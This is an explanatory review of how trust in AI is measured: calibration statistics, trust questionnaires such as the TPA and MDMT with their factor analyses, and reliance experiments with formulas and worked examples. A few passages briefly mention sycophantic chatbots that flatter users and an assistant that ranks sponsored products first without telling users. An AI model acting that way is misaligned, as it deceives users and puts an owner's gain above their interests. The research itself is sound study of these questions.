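The nine pertinence values add up to 1. In Stanton and Jensen's example, a critical-care doctor uses a diagnostic system and a student uses a music recommender, and both systems are 90% accurate. The risk is 10 for the doctor and 2 for the student, so the sufficiency of accuracy is 0.09 for the doctor (0.9 ÷ 10) and 0.45 for the student (0.9 ÷ 2). Multiplying each sufficiency value by the pertinence of accuracy gives the amount that accuracy adds to perceived technical trustworthiness, which is about 0.01 for the doctor and 0.09 for the student.

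Stanton and Jensen offer the formulas only as illustrations. Dividing by risk makes risk part of trust, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat the two as separate. The formulas also use the system's measured accuracy, as if the user knew it. They would give the same result for a doctor who wrongly believed the diagnostic system was 99% accurate as for one who knew the true figure. Researchers have to ask users what they believe and compare the answers with the system's record.

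### Calibration error

Accuracy describes a model's answers as a group, but a user has to decide whether to believe a particular one. The man with the sore back would gain little from knowing that a chatbot is right 90% of the time if it had low confidence in its answer about ibuprofen. A model can help by stating its confidence in words, such as "I'm 80% sure". Researchers can sometimes also read its internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the answer.

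A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. This property of the model is different from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its direction. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

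ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |

Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 10) = 10 percentage points, or 0.10. The model is overconfident about the answers it is surest of and underconfident about the rest. These errors cancel out overall, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 75% and 75 answers right.

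A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. If a model was right 75% of the time and gave 75% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but users could not tell which answers to doubt. So researchers also measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They use the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

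### What a model knows and what its users believe

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both statistics to people as well as models. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with a language model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's internal confidence.

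In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide, so their explanations did not convey useful information that the models had. Participants also had a higher calibration error than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

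The choice of questions may explain some of that overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers might have expected too much.

In the second experiment, another 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, compared with 34 for its short ones) made people more confident that an answer was correct, but did not help them recognise mistakes. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A company could therefore raise users' confidence in its chatbot by making the answers longer, without making them more accurate.

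People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the judgements participants made after seeing matching explanations. Participants became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most knew too little to correct the model. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look it up or ask an expert, so a model that expressed doubt accurately might help them more.

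All three models are now several generations old, so the gap may have changed. The experiments also measured perceived trustworthiness more than trust, since participants probably had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong.

### Who decides what counts as trustworthy

Critics object that technical scores leave out the social setting in which people use a system. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concludes that the research concentrates on technical precision and rarely examines who sets the criteria or whose harms count. In criminal justice, for example, fair procedure matters as much as accuracy. A system that predicts reoffending could score well on a benchmark even if defendants could not challenge its predictions.

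Those who choose the criteria can also misuse that power. Mehrotra and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", where organisations meet formal requirements without addressing the reasons people distrust them. A developer that chose its own tests and weights could pick a combination that ranked its model first. Official definitions can also change with politics. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the agency is revising, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Misinformation and environmental damage are both social-system harms that could still occur if a definition omitted them.

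In 34 of the 43 papers, Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measures. They also see no single correct way to put qualities such as accuracy and privacy on a common scale, because there is no true answer to how much trustworthiness a given score represents.

These are good reasons to distrust a single overall score, but not to stop testing systems. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that questionnaires and records of reliance leave a system's actual trustworthiness uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues needed to know which answers were correct to show that people were overconfident. Social criteria also require evidence about the system. For example, anyone who thinks defendants should be able to challenge a prediction has to check whether they can.

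Even a thorough test of the system cannot show whether anyone trusts it or comes to harm. A mental-health chatbot could pass every part of TrustMH-Bench while people who need help avoid it, or while a lonely user talks to it instead of seeing friends. An error rate also does not show how many people use the system, which researchers need to know to judge harm to public information.

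## Questionnaires: what they ask and how they have been validated

Researchers usually measure people's trust in an AI system with questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. A typical questionnaire contains several statements, called *items*, and people rate how far they agree with each one. Researchers use several items and average the ratings because anyone can misread a single statement or understand it in an unusual way, and averaging partly cancels out such errors.

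### The TPA scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common questionnaire, the Trust between People and Automation (TPA) scale, in 2000 for automated systems in general, not for AI specifically. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) explains that Jian and colleagues used a statistical method to sort words connected with trust in machines into groups. They found one group for trust and one for distrust, and drew 12 items from these groups. People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

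| Item, shortened | Counts towards | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| It is deceptive | Distrust | The system |
| It is underhanded | Distrust | The system |
| I am suspicious of it | Distrust | The person's attitude |
| I am wary of it | Distrust | The person's attitude |
| It will do harm | Distrust | The system |
| I am confident in it | Trust | The person's attitude |
| It provides security | Trust | The system |
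| It has integrity | Trust | The system |
| It is dependable | Trust | The system |
| It is reliable | Trust | The system |
| I can trust it | Trust | The person's attitude |
| I am familiar with it | Trust | The person's experience |

Researchers score the answers in two ways. Some reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 ratings into a single trust score. Others leave the ratings as they are and average trust and distrust separately. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data.

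The choice matters when someone's trust and distrust are not opposites. Suppose Amir answers 6 to every item, while Beth answers 4 to every trust item and averages 3.2 on the distrust items.

| | Amir | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven trust items | 6 | 4 |
| Average of the five distrust items | 6 | 3.2 |
| Distrust after reversal | 2 | 4.8 |
| Single score | (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12 = 4.33 | (7 × 4 + 5 × 4.8) ÷ 12 = 4.33 |

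Amir is ambivalent and Beth is lukewarm, but they have the same single score. Amir might have good reasons for his answers. In an example from Scharowski and colleagues, a person trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, and so checks every one. Separate scores for trust and distrust would show that Amir differs from Beth, but not whether he is ambivalent or just ticked 6 all the way down the page. Careful researchers therefore add items such as "select 2 here" to catch people who aren't reading.

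### How factor analysis works

Researchers use *factor analysis* to decide between one score and two. If people who call a system reliable also tend to call it dependable, a single hypothetical attitude, called a *factor*, might explain both answers. In *exploratory* factor analysis, researchers look for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, they decide in advance which items belong together, then test how closely a model with those groups reproduces the correlations in the data.

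The one-factor and two-factor models of the TPA differ only in the correlation between trust and distrust, which the two-factor model estimates from the data and the one-factor model in effect fixes at −1.

Researchers judge a model by its *fit indices*. Scharowski and colleagues relied on three, with conventional limits that other statisticians had proposed in 1999:

- The *comparative fit index* (CFI) shows how much better the model does than one in which all the items are unrelated. A perfect score is 1, and the limit is at least 0.95.
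- The *standardised root mean square residual* (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. A perfect score is 0, and the limit is at most 0.08.
- The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) also measures misfit, but adjusts for how complicated the model is, because adding more parameters makes any model fit better. A perfect score is 0, and the limit is below 0.06.

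### The largest test of the TPA with AI

Scharowski and colleagues analysed answers from 1,485 adults in the United States, having published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing, apparently without slowing down for a pedestrian.

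Participants filled in the TPA after each video, with "system" changed to "AI", which produced 2,970 sets of answers.

| Fit index | Limit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The one-factor model does not meet any of the limits for acceptable fit. Because the two-factor model fits clearly better, Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers never to combine the 12 items into one score. But that model's RMSEA of 0.103 is well above their own limit, so two factors do not fully explain the answers either. McGrath and colleagues tested the scale on 270 people and also found that a two-factor model had an acceptable CFI (0.96) but a high RMSEA (0.09).

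Some of the misfit may come from particular items. "Deceptive" and "underhanded" mean almost the same thing, so people's answers to them probably agree more closely than a general distrust factor would predict. Familiarity has little to do with trust, since a person may know a system well because it has often failed them. In the studies by McGrath and colleagues, the familiarity item correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system".

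Scharowski and colleagues also found the scale reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and counts as good above 0.80, was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. Participants completed two other questionnaires, one about trust in the particular situation and one about their emotions while watching.

| | Correlation with trust score | Correlation with distrust score |
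|---|---|---|
| Trust in the situation | 0.85 | −0.78 |
| Positive emotions | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Negative emotions | −0.32 | 0.46 |

The correlation of 0.85 is evidence of convergent validity, because the two questionnaires are supposed to measure similar things. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much more weakly than Jian and colleagues had found. Part of this correlation arises because the bad videos both lowered trust and raised distrust. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video.

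Scores also changed with the quality of the system.

| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Whether the system worked well accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. The scores were almost the same for a chatbot as for a car. Scharowski and colleagues count the effect of performance as evidence of criterion validity, since a measure of trust ought to respond to obvious failures.

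The test was easy, however, because everyone knows that 50 is smaller than 5,000, so participants could see at once which chatbot to distrust. Someone with a sore back who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen has no such advantage. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people could barely tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. TPA scores reflect the failures people notice, so a user who missed a chatbot's mistakes could give it the same high score as a user whose chatbot made none.

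### Is distrust separate from trust?

The TPA may have two factors because trust and distrust are separate attitudes, or because people answer negative statements differently from positive ones. Data from the TPA cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the distrust items are all negative and come before the trust items, which are all positive.

The idea that trust and distrust are separate comes from research on trust between people. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust is calm, while distrust involves stronger, negative emotions. Trust lets people take risks without worrying about bad outcomes, while distrust makes them dwell on those outcomes and protect themselves. Roy Lewicki and colleagues added that a person can have a lot of both or little of both. Someone who has never used a chatbot, for example, has no basis for either. A low trust score could therefore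 come from a newcomer, who needs information, or from a suspicious user, who may need a better system. Scharowski and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study that linked trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

People sometimes overlook or misunderstand negative statements, and this wording effect can create a second factor even if there is only one attitude. Researchers have found such factors in other questionnaires, about how easy software is to use and how attractive websites are. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that there are theoretical reasons to expect two factors for trust, though not for website design.

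This reply is not enough, because both explanations predict two factors. The correlations with emotions are ambiguous too, because some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement. This habit would strengthen the links between trust and positive emotions and between distrust and negative emotions, and weaken those between trust and negative emotions and between distrust and positive emotions, which is the pattern Scharowski and colleagues found.

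McGrath and colleagues reach a different conclusion from similar data. They accept that the second factor could be a result of the wording, or that a broader attitude of trust could lie behind both factors. Because the 12 items had a high alpha (0.94), they consider the TPA a sound measure of trust and average the items into one score. But a high alpha doesn't prove that a questionnaire measures only one thing, because two groups of related items can also produce it, especially when there are many items.

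A better test would separate wording from meaning by adding the item "I lack confidence in the AI", which is negatively worded but expresses an absence of trust rather than suspicion. Answers to it should group with the distrust items if negative wording creates the second factor, and with the trust items if distrust is a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues suggest instead checking whether high distrust predicts people's behaviour better than low trust does. Until someone has done this, it is safer to report two scores, because readers can combine them later but cannot split a single score.

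### The MDMT: performance and morality

The TPA also puts "reliable" and "has integrity" into the same trust score, although a system could have one quality without the other. For example, a shopping assistant might describe every product accurately but always recommend the one that earns its owner the highest commission.

Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) to separate trust in performance from trust in morality. They intended it to measure trust in both people and machines, particularly robots. They collected words related to trust, asked people whether each had more to do with someone's abilities or with personal relationships, and grouped the words statistically. The original version has 16 items, which people rate from 0 to 7.

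| Kind of trust | Group | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | Reliable, predictable, consistent, someone you can count on |
| Performance | Capable | Capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Sincere | Sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |
| Moral | Ethical | Ethical, principled, respectable, has integrity |

In a later experiment, Ullman and Malle gave people new information about robots and reported evidence that people distinguish these components of trust. They also published a longer version of their questionnaire that includes benevolence. Other researchers have used the two kinds of score to study sycophantic models, which agree with or flatter their users too much.

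People can also mark an item as "does not fit", so someone who thinks it is meaningless to call software sincere does not have to choose a number. But the moral score then comes only from people who think the words apply. If half the users of a chatbot reject the word "sincere" and the other half rate it 6, an average of 6 would be misleading unless the researcher also reported how many had rejected the word.

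### The Short Trust in Automation Scale

The TPA's twelve items are too many for some experiments. A researcher measuring how trust changes after each of a system's mistakes can't keep stopping people for a long questionnaire, which might itself affect how they use the system. McGrath and colleagues therefore shortened the TPA to three items, creating the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS).

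The full TPA was first given to 540 people in two studies. In the first study, participants read about an AI system that performed well or badly, and in the second, about one that acted fairly or unfairly. In one of the unfair cases, an assistant for choosing a phone plan put sponsored plans at the top of its list without telling the user. Participants trusted every system more when it performed well or acted fairly. People who generally trust machines also tended to trust the systems more, but trust in the systems had little connection with trust in other people.

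McGrath and colleagues then compared the 12 items. They preferred those that agreed closely with the rest of the scale, contributed most to its consistency, and correlated strongly with people's intention to use the system. The best three were about feeling confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it.

To test the short scale, the researchers recruited another 362 people for two further studies and gave about half of them the short version and the rest the full one. In the study of good and bad performance, the good assistant averaged 5.22 on the short scale and the bad one 2.66, compared with 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale. The short scale therefore separated the two assistants at least as well. Its alpha was 0.97, which partly reflects how similar the three statements are.

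None of the three items on the short scale mentions integrity, but scores also fell when the assistant hid its sponsorship. A researcher could use the scale to detect a loss of trust, but would need other questions to find out whether users now doubt the system's competence or its fairness.

Scores on the short scale also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because McGrath and colleagues chose the items partly for how well they predicted intentions, and because a person who has just agreed that they can trust an assistant will probably say they would follow its advice. The researchers recommend testing the scale against what people do, which may differ from what they intend.

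### Questionnaires for generative AI

The TPA and the S-TIAS have no items about affection or companionship. These feelings hardly matter for factory equipment, but they may matter for a chatbot that discusses its user's marriage. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes them in its Human-AI Trust Scale.

The researchers took 63 items from earlier questionnaires about trust in technology and in other people, and added nine based on interviews and group discussions. They gave all 72 to 1,546 people in China and the United States. Exploratory factor analysis suggested four factors. Removing items that fitted poorly or repeated others left 22.

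| Factor | Items | Example | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" | 0.94 |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable" | 0.86 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | The AI would keep what I confide in it to itself | 0.81 |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive" | 0.89 |

A structure found in one group of people may be partly due to chance, so the team tested it on another 1,426 people. The four-factor model fitted well and met the limits for CFI (0.956), SRMR (0.045) and RMSEA (0.055). The TPA's two-factor model missed the RMSEA limit.

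Sun and colleagues also checked whether the scale works the same way in both countries. The items related to the four factors similarly in each. But for some items, Chinese and American participants with the same underlying level of trust tended to give different ratings. Researchers who compare the countries' raw averages could therefore mistake a difference in how people answer for a difference in trust.

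This scale is more closely related to interpersonal harm than the TPA is. People with higher scores were more likely to say they felt addicted to generative AI (a correlation of 0.38), but they were also less lonely (−0.31). The team surveyed each person only once, so neither result shows that trust causes anything. Trust might lead people to become attached to AI, or heavy use might lead them to trust it. The addiction result also depends on a single question.

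Sun and colleagues sorted participants into six groups by their pattern of answers. The largest group (53.7%) combined high trust of every kind with low perceived risk. Another 3.7% scored high on both trust and risk. Sun and colleagues see this group as evidence that trust and distrust can coexist, but people who agree with every statement would also fall into it. Four of the five risk items come from the TPA's distrust items, so the doubt about negative wording applies here too.

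Other new scales divide trust differently. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) separates an emotional factor from a rational one. Part of its evidence that the two differ is that people who think more flexibly scored higher on only one of them, but that correlation was just 0.07. The scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* has three factors: trust in the tools' abilities, trust in them as social partners, and trust based on transparency. The transparency items ask whether people would trust the tools more if the tools could explain themselves or provide sources. Someone who doesn't trust generative AI at all could strongly agree, so a high score may reflect a demand for explanations rather than trust.

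### Reworded items and single questions

*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which is about changes to the TPA, warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity. According to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications that use the TPA with AI alter the items, and few researchers test the altered version. Even replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence" might matter, because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called.

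A questionnaire may also work differently with a new group of people or a new kind of AI. *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, by Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, describes a trial of several questionnaires with 122 people for a study of chatbots. They found only three factors in a validated trust scale that was supposed to have four. They also adapted a questionnaire about fairness at work, and the answers no longer distinguished the several kinds of fairness that the original had. With only 122 participants, some of these differences could be due to chance.

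Instead of using a long questionnaire, many researchers ask a single question of their own, such as "How much do you trust this AI?" Surveys of the public often do the same. This is quick, but researchers can't check whether the answer is consistent with answers to other items, and it doesn't show whether a person is thinking of the system's accuracy or the company's motives. Results are also hard to compare if every team writes its own question.

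Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers check the TPA's factors in their own data whenever they use it. Researchers with too few participants for this could publish their data for others to combine. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where the short scale was developed, has released *Data from 902 residents of the United States* (2025), which covers all four studies by McGrath and colleagues. Tolsdorf and colleagues propose a shared collection of questionnaires that would also record failed attempts at validation, which teams can easily miss at present when they choose a scale.

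### Rating a system without depending on it

Like many questionnaires, the TPA mixes trust with perceived trustworthiness. Seven of its 12 items describe the system, only four describe the person's attitude to it, and the last is about familiarity. The difference matters when the stakes are high. A woman who has seen a chatbot answer hundreds of questions correctly might agree that it is reliable and dependable, but still not trust it with her child's dose of medicine. Researchers could report the two kinds of item separately, or ask how much people trust the system with a specific task.

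Participants who only watch a video may not be able to trust the system at all, because trust, under the standard definitions, involves the possibility of being hurt. Participants in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues did not ride in the car or need the chatbot's answers, and on average they rated the risk in the good chatbot video at only 8 out of 100. Their answers may reflect how trustworthy the systems looked more than how much they trusted them. The study by McGrath and colleagues has a similar weakness because it asked people to imagine using a system.

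With videos and written descriptions, every participant sees the same behaviour, and a team can recruit over a thousand people without putting anyone in front of a dangerous car. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that future studies let people interact with AI in other ways. For example, a researcher could have participants answer questions using a chatbot and pay them for each correct answer, so that they would lose money by trusting it too much. Sun and colleagues surveyed people who already used generative AI but asked about "AI" in general, so one person might have been thinking of a coding tool and another of a companion app.

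People may also give answers that make them look good. An employee might praise a system because her manager chose it, or overstate her wariness to seem careful. A lonely man might be embarrassed to agree that AI is his close friend. If the people most attached to a chatbot are also the most reluctant to admit it, a questionnaire will underestimate attachment where it could do the most harm. Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure, and researchers can compare answers with usage records.

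### Moral words for machines

It is hard to know what people mean when they say that software has integrity. One person may mean that the company behind it is honest, another that the program is secure, and a third that it treats its users fairly. Items written about people can be even stranger when applied to AI. One item in the scale by Sun and colleagues is about whether AI would criticise the user in front of others, which most chatbots have no opportunity to do. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* uses items about whether AI is honest, keeps its promises and cares about people's well-being.

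There is evidence that people do not distinguish between benevolence and integrity in a machine. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item questionnaire based on the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues described. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the study combined them into a single factor, "human-like trust". A person can have one without the other, as in the example of the mentor who might use an employee's mistake for the company's benefit. With AI, people may have only a general impression that a system is on their side.

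One solution is to leave such items out. *Mortal vs. Machine* presents a scale for comparing trust in humans and robots. It omits benevolence because today's robots cannot have real goodwill and because many people stop answering when they reach such items. The scale keeps ability and adds *value congruence*, which is how closely the machine's priorities match the person's own. People can judge this without deciding whether a machine has intentions. For instance, a passenger who prefers comfort to speed might notice that a self-driving car puts speed first.

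Dropping the moral items would also have a drawback, because some people believe that a chatbot cares about them. That belief may be mistaken, but it could affect whether they tell the chatbot their secrets or turn to it instead of a friend. Researchers need questions about benevolence when they study companion chatbots, though they can probably do without them when they study navigation software.

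## Experiments on reliance: counting when people follow AI advice

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with questionnaires by having people do a task with an AI system's advice and counting how often people follow it. Someone who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer alone, so most researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice.

### The two-step experiment

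This method comes from research on how people take advice from each other, in which a "judge" makes a decision after hearing from an "advisor". *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version with an AI as the advisor:

1. Participants read a profile of someone, make a yes-or-no prediction about them and rate their confidence in it.
2. They see the AI's prediction and an explanation. To show that they have read it, they pick out the features of the profile that it highlights.
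3. They make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

In an experiment like this, the man with the sore back would say whether he thought he could take ibuprofen, read the chatbot's answer and then decide. A change from yes to no would suggest that he had relied on the chatbot, but wouldn't prove it, because people sometimes change their minds when they consider a question twice. A comparison group that answered twice without advice would show how often that happens.

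Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, also matters ethically. Two doctors might miss the same cancer after an AI gives them wrong advice, but the advice misled only the one whose first diagnosis was correct.

### Eight outcomes and three ways to label them

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 30, and only the person is right on the other 10. Alone, the person would get 60 right and the AI would get 80.

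The person then sees the AI's answers. They keep their own answer when it matches the AI's. When the two differ, they switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where the AI is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong.

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) and a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe three ways researchers label these combinations.

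| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases in the example | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
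| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

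The traditional view leaves out the person's first answer. It therefore counts the ten cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong as over-reliance, although the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view, which leaves out cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases.

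Federico Cabitza and colleagues developed the dominance view to study how far technology influences people's decisions, for better or worse. It keeps all eight combinations, but its labels are confusing because "over-reliance" covers any switch to the AI's answer. A person who rightly accepts a correction therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance". Most other research uses "over-reliance" only for following wrong advice.

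Leaving out cases where the AI agrees with a person's initial answer makes sense for measuring whether advice changes people's minds, but it also leaves a possible source of harm unmeasured. An AI that confirms a wrong answer may make a person surer of it and less likely to check. This matters especially for sycophantic chatbots. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing people's confidence before and after the advice, which many two-step experiments already record.

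### The formulas and what each one hides

Most of the usual measures are simple fractions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the measures in the table below. Two of them come from Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

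| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| RAIR | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8 |
| RSR | Correct first answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
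| Final accuracy | Correct final answers ÷ all cases | 78 ÷ 100 = 78% |

If a person's final answers match the AI's advice on 90 of 100 questions, but 60 of those answers matched before the person saw the advice, the agreement fraction of 90% overstates reliance. The person would have scored 60% even if they had ignored the AI completely.

The switch fraction removes this overlap but doesn't show whether the switches were wise. Another person might switch in all 30 cases where only the AI was right and in none of the others. Their switch fraction would also be 75%, but they would get 90 answers right instead of 78.

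RAIR and RSR do show the difference. The person in the example accepts most good corrections but gives up more than half of their own correct answers when the AI contradicts them. However, the scores don't show how many cases they come from. The RSR of 0.4 comes from only ten cases, so keeping one more correct answer would raise it to 0.5. The scores also don't show whether the person would have done better by always following the AI, which would have given a RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0 and 80 correct answers.

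Final accuracy can look good or bad depending on the comparison. The person scores 18 points higher than they would have alone but 2 points lower than the AI. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with advice do better than both people alone and the AI alone, so this person's reliance would not qualify.

The most confusing measures are over-reliance and under-reliance, because researchers divide by different things.

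| What researchers divide by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with wrong advice, or all with right advice | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5% |
| Only those cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% |
| All initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% |

The top row follows the traditional view. The middle row shows 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR, and the bottom row uses the formulas that Raees and Papangelis give. The same behaviour therefore counts as 80%, 60% or 15% over-reliance. In the bottom row, the person errs equally in both directions, but in the middle row they are three times as likely to follow bad advice as to reject good advice. Comparing over-reliance across two studies requires checking the formulas they use.

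When the answer is a number, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a woman values her flat at £200,000, an AI values it at £300,000 and she settles on £250,000, the weight of advice is her £50,000 change divided by the £100,000 gap between her first estimate and the AI's, or 0.5. Zero would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 2 here.) Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate.

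### Testing explanations with RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues used their two measures to test whether explanations help people use advice well. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. Half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that influenced the verdict.

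| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People accepted more good corrections when they saw explanations, though the result was barely statistically significant. RSR hardly changed, and Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people compliant. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop in RSR of about ten percentage points, which would mean that explanations also led people to give up correct answers.

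In November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported a similar pattern. Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people who saw explanations rejected wrong advice no more often than people who didn't (37.7% against 40.0%). A reader who saw only the overall score might think explanations had helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

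### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments since 2018 that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, not just how often they agreed with it. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance (RAIR), nine relative self-reliance (RSR) and only eight under-reliance. Researchers have therefore paid more attention to people who follow bad advice than to people who reject good advice, although either mistake could harm someone deciding whether a symptom needs a doctor.

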